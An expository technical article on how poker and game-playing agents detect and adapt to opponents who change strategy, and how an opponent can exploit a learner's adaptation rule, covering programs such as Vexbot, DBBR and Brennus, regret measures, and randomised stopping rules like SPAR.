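A limit on exploitability caps what an exploiter loses per hand, but the exploiter still has to notice when its opponent changes strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, three rounds are enough to reveal a switch to constant scissors, because both players see every throw. Changes are harder to detect in poker, because players see only some of the cards and luck dominates the result of any single hand.

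### Why winnings are a slow alarm

The obvious warning sign is a falling win rate. Billings gives an uncertainty of about 0.03 small bets per hand for matches of at least 40,000 hands of two-player limit hold'em. This implies a standard deviation of about 6 big blinds for a single hand, 60 times a drop of 10 bb/100 (0.1 big blinds per hand).

The formula for detecting a change in frequency also works for winnings, with the variance of a hand's result, σ², in place of p(1 − p):

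n ≈ 2σ² ln(1/a) / d²

With σ = 6, d = 0.1 and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the exploiter needs about 21,600 hands to notice that its exploit has stopped working. Results vary more in no-limit games because players can bet more. If the standard deviation were 9 big blinds, the exploiter would need about 49,000 hands.

| Drop in win rate (bb/100) | Hands to detect, σ = 6 | Hands to detect, σ = 9 | Cost of the delay at σ = 6 (big blinds) |
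|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21,600 | 49,000 | 2,160 |
| 25 | 3,500 | 7,800 | 860 |
| 50 | 860 | 1,900 | 430 |
| 100 | 220 | 490 | 220 |

A small drop in win rate costs the exploiter more in total than a large one, because it takes much longer to notice. Billings argues that a program should learn about its opponent within 100 hands, since people rarely play thousands. An exploiter can't detect even a drop of 100 bb/100 that quickly from its winnings alone.

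### Counting actions instead

Suppose an exploiter bluffs once every 20 hands, betting 2 big blinds into a pot of 4, and always loses when the opponent calls. If the opponent folds half the time, each bluff earns 1 big blind on average. If the opponent starts folding only one time in six, each bluff loses 1 big blind on average, and the exploiter's win rate drops by 10 bb/100. An exploiter that counts folds can detect this change after about 12 bluffs, or about 250 hands instead of 21,600.

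Tracking fold frequencies has less of an advantage over tracking winnings if the opponent spreads its change over many situations. The same loss could come from ten situations like this one, with the opponent folding 3.3 percentage points less often in each. Detecting the change in any one of them would then take about 27,000 hands, longer than detecting it from winnings. Pooling all ten reduces this to about 2,700 hands, but only if the exploiter knows which situations to pool.

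These figures also assume that the exploiter starts testing at the moment the opponent changes. If it starts at the beginning of the match, a long successful period pushes the ratio far below 1, and the ratio has to climb back. A standard remedy, CUSUM, resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This gives false alarms many more chances, so the threshold has to be higher. A threshold of 1,000 allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 bluffs (20,000 hands) on average, and detects the change in the first example after about 570 hands. With the same limit on false alarms, a test based on winnings would need about 71,000 hands.

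An agent that tracks only betting frequencies can also miss a change. An opponent who starts bluffing more but betting its good hands less may bet as often as before. Only the cards shown at the end of a hand would reveal the difference.

### Taking the luck out of results

An agent can also keep watching its results but remove some of the luck from them. Billings's reanalysis of Gautam Rao's match against PsOpti1 reduced the standard error by nearly two thirds, as much as playing about eight times as many hands would have. A reduction of that size would cut the 21,600-hand wait to about 2,800 hands. But the method requires knowing both players' cards, so it suits analysis after a match better than decisions during one.

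*Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and colleagues, 2013) uses a method that estimates a program's winnings during play. The opponent can't see the program's cards, so it would have acted the same way if the program had made the same bets with different ones. After each hand, the program calculates what it would have won with every hand it could have held, and weights each result by how likely it was to bet that way with those cards. It also calculates what would have happened if it had folded earlier. These extra results make the estimates depend less on luck. When the opponent's cards stay hidden, the estimates become slightly biased, but earlier tests suggested that the bias was small compared with this benefit.

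Unlike action counts, these estimates measure money directly, so the program doesn't have to guess which of the opponent's habits matter.

### Forgetting, recognising and anticipating

Detecting a change is only useful if the agent then does something about it. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they handle opponents who change:

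- Some ignore the possibility and treat the opponent as fixed.
- Some forget, giving way to recent observations without modelling the opponent.
- Some prepare for a particular kind of opponent, such as one who always tries to minimise the agent's payoff.
- Some learn a model of the opponent and update both the model and their reply when the opponent changes.
- Some assume that the opponent is modelling them, and reason about what it will expect.

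The survey also distinguishes opponents who change slowly from those who change abruptly. Gradually forgetting old evidence suits slow change, but after an abrupt switch an agent does better if it discards that evidence at once or recognises a style it already knows how to beat. Only two of the six poker programs described below are designed to forget old evidence, and none of the six reasons about an opponent who is modelling it.

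### Updating a single model

Vexbot, which Billings, Davidson and colleagues presented in *Game tree search with adaptation in stochastic imperfect information games* (2004), gradually forgets old hands:

1. For each sequence of bets, it records how often the opponent folded, called and raised, and how strong the opponent's cards were at showdown.
2. Before each decision, it searches through the ways the betting could continue, using these records to predict the opponent's actions and its own chance of winning.
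3. It chooses the action with the highest estimated value. A variant randomises its choice to be less predictable.
4. When it makes a new observation, it multiplies the weight of the old ones in that situation by a decay factor, such as 0.95.

With a decay factor of 0.95, the latest 20 observations carry 64% of the weight. After an opponent changes, its old behavior still makes up about half of the estimate 14 observations later, and about a tenth after 45. If the situation arises once in 20 hands, 14 observations take about 280 hands and 45 take about 900.

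Forgetting old observations faster makes the estimate noisier. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, an estimate of a 50% frequency has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, however long the match lasts. A factor of 0.99 reduces this to 3.5 points, but after the opponent changes, it takes 69 observations for the old behavior's weight in the estimate to fall to half.

Betting can follow 6,561 different sequences to a showdown, and most of them are rare, so Vexbot also uses data from similar sequences, such as those with the same total number of raises. In Billings's example, five exact matches receive 23% of the weight, a group of 20 similar hands receives about 50%, and a broader group of 75 hands receives most of the rest. The exact matches receive a larger share as more of them accumulate.

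Vexbot played six programs in matches of at least 40,000 hands and beat them all. It won 60.1 bb/100 from Poki, 47.7 from Jagbot, a simple fixed program, 34.9 from Hobbybot, a slowly adapting program, and only 5.2 from PsOpti4. It won 104 from a program that always called and 298 from one that always raised.

The win over PsOpti4 may have depended on a bug that Schauenberg (2006) reports in *Opponent Modelling and Search in Poker*, which affected the version used in those experiments. Schauenberg's BRPlayer, a program closely related to Vexbot, won 16.5 bb/100 from the faulty version but lost 0.9 to the corrected one over three matches of 40,000 hands. In three longer matches against the corrected version, BRPlayer was behind in all three after 5,000 hands, ahead in one after 50,000, and ahead in all three after 500,000. Even if it forgets old data promptly, a program that learns this slowly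 can't keep up with a strong opponent that changes strategy every few thousand hands.

A program can avoid some early mistakes by starting from equilibrium. Ganzfried and Sandholm did this in their 2011 paper with a program called DBBR, short for deviation-based best response:

1. It plays a near-equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands and counts the opponent's actions.
2. It estimates the opponent's frequencies using the imaginary equilibrium hands described earlier, but only five for each situation, so real observations soon dominate.
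3. It builds a full model by adjusting the equilibrium strategy to fit those frequencies. If an opponent raises 30% of the time where equilibrium play raises 50%, the model assumes that the opponent has stopped raising with the weakest of those hands.
4. It plays a best response to this model, and recalculates both every 50 hands.

The table shows average winnings in bb/100 over 3,000-hand matches, including the first 1,000 hands of equilibrium play.

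| Opponent | Near-equilibrium play throughout | DBBR |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 64.6 | 71.9 |
| Always calls | 58.2 | 93.0 |
| Always raises | 79.1 | 139.1 |
| Plays at random | 85.4 | 176.9 |
| GUS2 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 66.5 | 115.6 |
| Tommybot | 55.2 | 105.4 |

Ganzfried and Sandholm chose the last three because all three had finished at the bottom of earlier computer poker competitions. DBBR adapts slowly to opponents who change because its counts never fade. After 100 observations of an old habit, it needs about 100 of a new one to move its estimate halfway.

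DBBR's results also show that a fall in winnings doesn't always mean the opponent has changed strategy. Against GUS2 and the program that always raised, DBBR's win rate fell for several hundred hands after it began exploiting. The constant raiser, at least, hadn't changed. DBBR had rarely made certain raises during the equilibrium phase, so it had little data on how the opponent would respond to them. In hand 1,006, it raised on the final betting round with only a ten high, expecting weak hands to fold as they would at equilibrium, but the opponent kept raising.

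Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest checking the win rate periodically and returning to equilibrium play when it is too low. If the standard deviation is 6 big blinds per hand, the average win rate over 1,000 hands has a standard error of 19 big blinds per 100 hands. This check can therefore separate very weak opponents from strong ones, but it is unlikely to catch the early stages of counter-exploitation.

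### Switching between prepared strategies

An agent needs less data to choose among a few prepared strategies than to estimate thousands of frequencies. *Adaptive play in Texas Hold'em Poker* (Maîtrepierre, Mary and Munos, 2008) describes Brennus, a limit hold'em program that treats this choice as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler facing several slot machines has to decide how often to play the one that has paid best and how often to try the others.

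1. Brennus has five styles, built from a tight, aggressive model of play and a loose, passive one. Each style interprets the opponent's bets differently when estimating its cards.
2. For each style, it calculates the average winnings per hand and an uncertainty margin, s√(2 ln n / nᵢ). Here s is the standard deviation of the style's results, n is the total number of hands and nᵢ is the number played in that style. It plays the style with the highest sum of average and margin.
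3. It also watches the best style's average over the last 200 hands. If this falls below the style's overall average minus the margin, Brennus concludes that the opponent has adapted. It then discards everything before the last 200 hands and recalculates.

In the third step, Brennus explicitly decides whether something has changed, which Vexbot never does, but it bases that decision on noisy winnings. Suppose Brennus has played 1,000 hands, 400 of them in its current style, and the result of each hand has a standard deviation of 6 big blinds. The margin is then about 110 bb/100, and the average over 200 hands has a standard error of 42 bb/100, so a real drop of 10 bb/100 would barely affect the chance of an alarm. Maîtrepierre and colleagues show an alarm near hand 370 of one match, but a run of bad cards could have caused it.

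Bard and colleagues point out another weakness. The guarantees for this type of bandit assume that no opponent manipulates the payoffs, which is exactly what a poker opponent may do. Their own program uses a method designed for adversaries, together with robust responses prepared in advance:

1. Before play, they computed data biased responses to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, using at least 8.4 million hands of data for each. They aimed for an exploitability of about 10 bb/100 within the simplified game.
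2. They also built imitations of the competition programs, and selected four responses that together did well against these imitations.
3. During a match, the program plays a weighted mixture of the four and gives each at least 2% of the weight. This keeps every response's lines of play in use, which the estimates need to avoid bias.
4. After each hand, it uses the imaginary hands described above to estimate what all four responses would have earned. It adds these estimates to running totals and shifts weight towards the responses with the highest totals.

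Brennus learns only about the style it has just played, whereas this program learns about every response from every hand. The table shows average winnings, in bb/100, over 3,000-hand matches against the imitations.

| Strategy | Against the four programs that the small portfolio targets | Against all 13 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium play | 36.9 | 17.4 |
| One fixed robust response to pooled data | 68.3 | 27.5 |
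| Four responses, ordinary bandit | 68.0 | 27.5 |
| Four responses, weighted after each hand | 73.3 | 29.3 |
| Larger portfolio, weighted after each hand | 66.0 | 29.0 |

The fixed robust response achieved about 85% of the small portfolio's gain over equilibrium play, so adapting during the match added relatively little. The larger portfolio did worse against the four targets because it spent time testing responses it didn't need.

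Bard and colleagues then reran the 2011 competition with the four-response program in place of their original entry. It averaged 31.7 bb/100, compared with 27.7 for the runner-up, although they hadn't built any of its responses for that year's field. Their original entry had won 22.4 and finished third.

The running totals count old hands as much as recent ones, which could delay the program's reaction when the opponent switches strategy. If one response leads another by a steady margin for 1,000 hands, and the switch then reverses that margin, the totals won't be level until hand 2,000. The method's performance guarantee is relative to the best single response over the whole match, so it doesn't ensure that the program will follow each change.

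### Memory learned through training

The designers of these programs decided how much weight to give old and new evidence. AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues published in May 2026, instead learns during training how to use its memory. One transformer, a neural network that relates the items in a sequence to one another, converts the actions and visible cards of each finished hand into a short numerical summary. A second transformer turns those summaries into a description of the session so far. The program combines this description with the current cards and betting, which it processes separately.

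In Leduc poker, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blind per hand against flawed opponents, while a program without memory that trained only against versions of itself won about 0.5. AlphaExploitem's winnings fell by roughly the size of that gap when it played without its record of earlier hands.

Murgoci and colleagues assume in training that flawed opponents don't adapt. This does little to teach the agent, AlphaExploitem, that a calling station may suddenly become aggressive, or that the latest ten hands may matter more than the previous fifty. The training did include earlier copies of AlphaExploitem that could react to its play, but the experiments don't show whether this taught it to notice a switch. AlphaExploitem can also remember only a limited number of hands, so in a long match it forgets old ones whether or not the opponent has changed.

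Language models can also use a written record of past hands. Murgoci and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which such models struggled to match specialised poker programs, especially against equilibrium play. The benchmark measured general playing strength, and a model could play mediocre poker and still be good at noticing a change. The rock-paper-scissors experiments described earlier suggest that strong language models can track an opponent's patterns, but the bots they faced never changed their rule.

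### Tests against opponents that change

The most direct test would be to switch an opponent's strategy at a known hand and measure how long the agent takes to respond. None of the experiments with these six programs measured this delay.

| Program | What happens to old evidence | Opponents that could change during play |
|---|---|---|
| Vexbot | Fades gradually | Hobbybot, Poki and four people |
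| BRPlayer | Keeps its full weight | Poki |
| DBBR | Keeps its full weight | No deliberate switchers |
| Brennus | Brennus discards it after an alarm | Vexbot |
| Bard and colleagues' portfolio | Stays in the running totals | No deliberate switchers |
| AlphaExploitem | Depends on training and memory length | One Kuhn player |

Poki adapts in a limited way, using a model of its opponent to adjust how it values its own cards, while people can change their play much more freely. Vexbot beat three intermediate players by 13.6 to 44.0 bb/100 in matches of 773 to 1,507 hands, and lost 2.2 bb/100 to an expert over 3,739 hands. The standard errors would be roughly 10 to 22 bb/100, and Billings treats the results as anecdotal. Vexbot's win rate rose noticeably after the first 200 to 400 hands, which suggests that it was learning how its opponents played, but doesn't necessarily mean that it followed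 later changes in their play.

The match between Brennus and Vexbot is the closest to a contest between two adaptive programs. Brennus won by about 5 bb/100 over ten sessions of 1,000 hands, and both programs' memories were cleared after each session. (The paper gives the unit as small blinds, but its figures for other matches agree with Billings's results in small bets.) The standard error over that many hands is about 6 bb/100, so the win could easily have been luck.

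In a longer match against Vexbot, Brennus mainly used two styles between hands 1,500 and 2,500, then favored two others for the next 1,000 hands. Maîtrepierre and colleagues interpret this as a response to Vexbot's adaptation, but random swings in winnings could have produced the same pattern. Brennus also did better against Vexbot with five styles than with one. It finished eighth of 17 in the 2007 computer poker competition, which its designers attribute partly to limited computing time and partly to opponents that played close to equilibrium.

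AlphaExploitem faces only one opponent that changes strategy, alternating every 50 hands between the maniac and the habitual folder. An agent that recognised each switch immediately could win an average of 0.625 chips per hand, while equilibrium play wins 0.072. This opponent would make a good test of detection speed, but Murgoci and colleagues didn't measure how AlphaExploitem's play changed after each switch.

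## Can an opponent exploit the way an agent adapts?

A rule for adapting is itself a fixed strategy. The agent's actions change from hand to hand, but the rule that turns past play into the next action stays the same. An opponent who knows the rule can predict how the agent will respond to any sequence of moves and choose the sequence that wins the most. Adding a second rule for when to change the first doesn't help, because the two rules together are still fixed.

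The poker program DBBR starts exploiting after 1,000 hands and never discounts old observations. An opponent who knew this could show one habit for those 1,000 hands and then drop it. DBBR's estimate would take about another 1,000 hands to move halfway to the opponent's new behavior.

### Getting taught and exploited

Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the get-taught-and-exploited problem. The opponent feigns a weakness, waits for the exploiter to commit, and then punishes the commitment.

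Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors plays equilibrium until it has seen a certain number of rocks in a row, then throws paper until it loses a round. An opponent who knows this can throw exactly that many rocks, which break even on average against equilibrium play, then throw scissors to win the next round. The agent stops throwing paper after that loss, but the opponent can immediately start again. The table shows the expected results over 1,000 rounds.

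| Rocks before the agent commits | Agent wins from a player who always throws rock | Agent loses to the deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 997 | 250 |
| 10 | 990 | 90 |
| 30 | 970 | 32 |
| 100 | 900 | 9 |

Three rocks pass the earlier statistical test, which has a 5% risk of a false alarm, but that test is valid only if the opponent isn't choosing its throws to pass it. An agent that waits for about 30 rocks gives up roughly 30 units against either opponent. In general, waiting about √T rounds in a match of T rounds keeps both amounts near √T.

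In poker, an opponent can fake a weakness to bait an agent into adapting. Some of this bait loses the opponent money, such as folding kings, and an agent that risks only what it gained from such mistakes is safe. But against equilibrium play, an opponent can imitate a nit, a player who folds too often, without losing money on average.

### A cycle that beats a counting learner

An opponent may not need a long period of bait. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study learners that look only at how often their opponent has taken each action. One of these learners always plays the best response to the past counts. In one example, it plays matching pennies and wins a unit when the coins match. It may also sit out, which pays it a tiny amount and the deceiver nothing, so the game is very nearly zero-sum. The deceiver simply alternates tails and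 heads:

| Round | Deceiver's past heads / tails | Learner's best response | Deceiver plays | Deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 | Heads (by a tie-break rule) | Tails | 1 |
| 2 | 0 / 1 | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 3 | 1 / 1 | Sit out | Tails | 0 |
| 4 | 1 / 2 | Tails | Heads | 1 |
| 5 | 2 / 2 | Sit out | Tails | 0 |
| 6 | 2 / 3 | Tails | Heads | 1 |

The last two steps repeat indefinitely, so the deceiver earns 501 units in 1,000 rounds. If it had to announce a fixed mixed strategy and the learner best-responded, it could earn no more than about 0. The deceiver plays 500 heads and 500 tails, so a learner that only counts heads and tails will never detect the pattern, although a test for runs would quickly detect the alternation.

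The option to sit out protects the learner here. Without it, the learner would choose heads whenever the counts were level, and the deceiver would win every round.

Ahmadi and colleagues define the deception bonus as the total payoff from the best possible sequence of actions, minus the total payoff from the best fixed mixed strategy that the player could announce in advance. Under this definition, deception means using early play to create an expectation and later play to profit from it, as a pool shark does by losing a few games before suggesting a bet. Randomising and bluffing at equilibrium frequencies don't count as deception.

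In random 25-round games, the average bonus against the counting learner was much larger when the game was zero-sum than when the players' payoffs were unrelated. In zero-sum games, the bonus also grew with the number of actions. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that a larger game is more likely to offer a very profitable reply to each of the learner's predictable moves.

Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding the best deception is NP-hard even in zero-sum games, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Getting within any constant factor of the best payoff is also NP-hard. In one of their games, a deceiver with only five actions needs 12,901 rounds to set up and collect its first profit.

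The difficulty of computing the best deceptive sequence gives an adaptive agent limited protection, because it applies to the worst case and a deceiver can profit without the best sequence, as the alternating player does. In small games, a computer can find the best sequence easily. For rock-paper-scissors over 100 rounds, the exact method takes on the order of 27 million steps. Keeping the agent's learning rule secret may not be enough either. A deceiver who knows that the agent uses one of a few rules with short memories can experiment and still earn nearly half of the best deceptive payoff in a long match, provided that the game includes an action that gives both players a payoff of zero.

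### Why low-regret learners are safer

The counting learner fails because the deceiver can calculate its next move. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) note in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* that in matching pennies, an opponent who can simulate a deterministic learner beats it every round. Hartline (2026) generalizes the argument in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. In each round, an adversary assigns a reward of 0 to the action the learner is about to choose and 1 to every other action. The learner gets no reward, although repeating some single action would have earned a reward of 1 in at least half of the rounds.

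Hartline also notes that the counting rule, known as follow-the-leader, is optimal against an environment that draws from the same distribution every round. Good results against fixed opponents are therefore very weak evidence of how an agent will do against an opponent that plans.

A low-regret learner with private randomness doesn't have this weakness, because the earlier limit on an opponent's winnings in two-player zero-sum games holds even if the opponent knows the learner's algorithm. The learner can also exploit opponents. With exponential weighting, its expected regret over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors is at most about 47 units. The best single choice against the 40/30/30 opponent earns 100 units on average, so the learner earns at least about 53. A deceptive opponent can win at most about 47 units from it on average.

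A deceiver has little reason to plan the order of its moves against such a learner. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (Overman, 2026) describes an earlier result for an idealised version of exponential weighting that adjusts continuously. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's total payoff depends only on how much it plays each action overall, so switching between actions gains nothing over a constant mixture.

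### Games that are not zero-sum

Low regret doesn't always prevent manipulation in games that aren't two-player zero-sum, such as poker with a rake or with three or more players. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a mixed strategy to which the other player best-responds. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the ordinary value of the game. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) showed that, under mild assumptions, a planner can always get nearly the Stackelberg value per round from a low-regret learner. In some games, the planner can get much more.

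Their example works against mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose past record is clearly worse than the best. Exponential weighting is one of these. Each cell gives the planner's payoff, then the learner's, with 0.1 standing in for a small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom, but a learner that expects Bottom will choose Middle. No fixed mixture earns the planner more than 0. Instead, it plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. If the learner simply follows the best record, the match goes like this:

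| Rounds | Planner plays | Learner plays | Record of Left / Middle / Right at the end | Planner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50 / −500 / 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 / −450 / 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450 / 0 / 0 | 900 |

Middle does so badly in the first 500 rounds that the learner avoids it until the end, even though Middle has become the best reply. The learner earns 0 in total, the same as the best single action would have earned, so its regret is zero.

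Swap regret, a stricter measure, does capture the mistake. It measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing each action, wherever it occurred, with some other action. Here, the learner would have earned 450 more by playing Middle in the 450 rounds when it played Right. Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret keeps a separate record for each action, covering the rounds in which it played that action. When it starts playing Right, it begins a new record, soon finds that Middle would do better, and switches.

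Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can't earn appreciably more than the Stackelberg value per round from any learner with low swap regret. If the learner has only two actions, ordinary low regret is enough. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which a planner can beat the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), a planner facing a learner with low swap regret does best in a long match by playing the same Stackelberg strategy every round, so it gains nothing from deceptive timing.

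An agent that tracks changes quickly can still be exploited. Fikioris and colleagues describe a learner that has low regret over every stretch of the match, not just the whole match, so it keeps up with an opponent who switches. In a game where each player has three actions, an opponent that plans ahead and switches whenever the learner has fully committed to one action earns about 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

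A planner can also gain by timing its actions against a slow learner, even when it can't beat the Stackelberg value. In Overman's "train-then-harvest" game, one of the planner's actions has no payoff but teaches the learner to choose a particular column, and the other has a payoff of 1 whenever the learner is in that column. If the learner is slow enough that it is still adjusting when the match ends, the planner can earn 0.55 per unit of time by training for the first fifth of the match and harvesting for the rest, compared with 0.50 from the best constant mixture.

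In poker, a strategy covers many decisions in sequence, and researchers have proposed several definitions of swap regret for such games. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduced profile swap regret, which is low exactly when a learner can't be manipulated in a broad class of two-player games that includes poker. The paper also gives an efficient learning algorithm that limits a planner's total gain over the Stackelberg value to the order of √(dT), where d measures the size of the game. In full-sized poker d is enormous, so the limit would offer little protection in a match of realistic length.

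Several learners at a table can each have low swap regret and still be open to manipulation as a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that protect the group if every member uses them, but they have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The paper also proves that no efficient alternative exists for games in general, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty. The learners could avoid this problem by sharing private random draws, but at a poker table that would be collusion.

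### Regret that counts the opponent's reactions

Both kinds of regret compare what the agent earned with what it would have earned against the same sequence of opposing moves. An adaptive opponent would have moved differently if the agent had played differently. Suppose an exploiter mixes paper into equilibrium play with weight 0.1 and collects 3 units from the 40/30/30 opponent in 300 rounds. Constant paper would have earned 30 against the same moves, so the exploiter's regret is 27. An attentive opponent would have noticed constant paper within three or four rounds, so most of those 27 units were never available.

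*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, repeated policy regret, that takes such reactions into account. It compares the agent's result with what another strategy would have earned if the opponents had responded to that strategy's moves. The paper's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players earn more by both cooperating than by both defecting, but each does better in any single round by defecting. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, each earns 0.6 per round. Tit-for-tat has low repeated policy regret, but its ordinary regret is high because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned more. Learners who minimise ordinary regret end up defecting and earn only 0.2 each per round.

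No algorithm can keep this kind of regret low against every opponent. For example, an opponent might play badly forever if the agent's first throw is rock and perfectly otherwise, and the agent would discover this too late. Liu and colleagues therefore require opponents to behave similarly after similar histories, and they limit how much the comparison strategy may change over time. One of their algorithms also needs opponents to change strategy slowly. A poker opponent who is setting a trap has no reason to meet these conditions on its behavior, so the measure is more useful for defining an exploiter's goal than for deciding how it should play.

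### "I think that you think"

An agent could instead try to predict the deception. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this theory of mind and rank it as the most sophisticated of their five approaches. *Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Vidal, 2003) discusses "n-level" agents, which build models of other agents nested to a chosen depth. In rock-paper-scissors, a level-0 player might favor rock out of habit. A level-1 player expects rock and throws paper, a level-2 player expects paper and throws scissors, and a level-3 player expects scissors and throws rock.

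More depth isn't automatically better. Scissors beats the level-1 player but loses to the level-0 player, so an agent that overestimates its opponent by one level loses every round. The agent has to be exactly one level ahead, and it has to guess correctly at every level below its own. Suppose each guess is right with a fixed probability, with errors equally likely to point to either of the other throws. The agent's average winnings per round then shrink quickly as the chain gets longer:

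| Guesses in the chain | Each right 90% of the time | Each right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

This result is calculated from a simple assumption, not measured in real players. The students in Brockbank's experiments reliably beat only the simpler bots, which is some indirect evidence that deep reasoning would often be wasted on people. The experiments tested pattern learning, not nested reasoning, but someone who can't find a pattern in two throws is unlikely to be tracking a third-level deception. Strong language models did better than the students, so an agent that faces software may need to reason more deeply.

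The regress never settles if each player keeps responding to the other's latest move. In Hartline's example, two players take turns best-responding in a version of rock-paper-scissors. They cycle endlessly through the six combinations in which their throws differ. Each player uses every throw a third of the time, as at equilibrium, but anyone who knows the cycle can predict the next throw.

At equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither gains by reasoning one level further, even if they know each other's probabilities.

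## Do changes of strategy have to be unpredictable?

An agent that can't out-guess its opponent can try to be unpredictable by randomising both its moves within a strategy and when it switches strategies. The rock-paper-scissors agent that plays equilibrium until it has seen ten rocks in a row chooses its early throws at random, but anyone who knows the rule can tell when it will start throwing paper.

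Hiding that moment reduces the damage. Suppose that after each rock the agent privately draws a random number from one to ten and switches to paper if it is one. It still switches after ten rocks on average, so it wins about as much as before from a player who always throws rock. A deceiver who knows the rule but can't see the draws does best by alternating rock and scissors. One time in ten, the rock triggers the switch and the scissors wins a unit. Otherwise both throws break even on average. The deceiver gains about 50 units over 1,000 rounds, compared with 90 against the fixed count of ten.

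In a two-player zero-sum game, a low-regret learner with private randomness doesn't need to hide when it will change strategy, because the earlier limit on an opponent's winnings holds even if the opponent knows the learner's algorithm. Hiding the timing matters more for an agent that commits to a strategy all at once and needs it to work in the next game.

### Testing a strategy while the opponent watches

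Lyu and Xu study that kind of commitment. A player tries a strategy in practice games against an opponent who sees every result and may adapt. After each game, the player decides whether to stop. Once it stops, it either relies on the strategy for one more game or abstains.

Let Vₙ be the strategy's chance of winning the next game after n practice games, and let q be the chance the player wants, called the target. The player sees wins and losses but never Vₙ itself. It needs a rule that meets two conditions, where ε is an accepted probability of error (not a limit on exploitability, as in earlier sections):

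- The rule is reliable if, whatever the opponent does, the player has at most an ε chance of relying on a strategy that has fallen below q.
- The rule is useful if the player has at least a 1 − ε chance of correctly relying on a good strategy within its budget of games. A good strategy starts at least d above q and loses its advantage slowly.

An agent can't tell from past results alone whether its strategy still works. Suppose the strategy wins 65% of its first 500 games, on average, against each of two opponents. One opponent never changes, and the other fixes the weakness right after game 500. The first 500 results follow the same probabilities against both, but only the first opponent still has the weakness in game 501. Using the same strategy in that game might reveal the fix, but it would also give the opponent another chance to adapt.

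### Why a public stopping rule fails

Suppose the stopping time, τ, depends only on the wins and losses. An opponent who knows the rule can then tell when the player will stop. It can keep losing with some probability p above q until that moment, and then repair the weakness completely. Until τ, it behaves exactly like an opponent who never adapts. If Pₚ stands for probabilities against the opponent who never adapts, and P′ for those against the opponent who repairs at τ, then

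Pₚ(player stops and relies on the strategy) = P′(player stops and relies on the strategy, with V at τ equal to 0) ≤ ε

The two sides are equal because the results up to τ have the same probabilities against both opponents. The limit of ε comes from the reliability condition, since relying on the strategy is always a mistake against the second opponent. With ε = 5%, any reliable rule of this kind must therefore reject even a permanently good strategy at least 95% of the time, so it can't be useful.

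Randomising only the final decision doesn't help. Suppose the player stops at a predictable time and then tosses a private coin to decide whether to rely on the strategy. The opponent can make the repair without knowing how the coin lands. Relying on the strategy only 5% of the time limits mistakes to 5%, but it also means using a good strategy only 5% of the time.

The player therefore has to keep its stopping time unpredictable and spread it over many possible games. An opponent can pick a game in advance and repair the weakness right after it, so the probability that the player stops after any particular game and relies on the strategy can't exceed ε. For the rule to be useful, these probabilities must add up to at least 1 − ε. At ε = 5%, this requires at least 19 possible stopping points.

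One simple method is to divide the practice games into 40 equal blocks, secretly choose one, and rely on the strategy if it does well enough in that block. If the opponent makes its repair during the practice games, there is only a 1 in 40 chance that it falls in the chosen block. Lyu and Xu set the pass mark so that, if the opponent has already made its repair, the strategy has at most a 1 in 40 chance of passing by luck. Together these risks come to at most 5%. But the method ignores the results of the other 39 blocks.

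### SPAR, step by step

Lyu and Xu's own rule, SPAR (Sequential Private Accumulated-excess Rule), uses every result:

1. The player secretly draws a threshold U, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. It sets an evidence score K to a cap κ, which in a long test is slightly below ε, and an accumulated excess S to 0.
2. After each game, it multiplies K by 1 + δ/q for a win or by 1 − δ/(1 − q) for a loss. This is a likelihood ratio like the ones used earlier, comparing a win probability of q + δ with one of q.
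3. If K is now above the cap, the player adds the surplus to S and sets K back to κ.
4. If S has reached U, the player stops and relies on the strategy. If it runs out of practice games first, it abstains.

With q = 0.6, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.0125 and a long test, the cap is about 0.049. Four games might then go as follows:

| Game | Result | K before the cap | K after the cap | Accumulated excess S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
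| 1 | Win | 0.0500 | 0.0490 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | Loss | 0.0474 | 0.0474 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | Win | 0.0484 | 0.0484 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | Win | 0.0494 | 0.0490 | 0.0015 |

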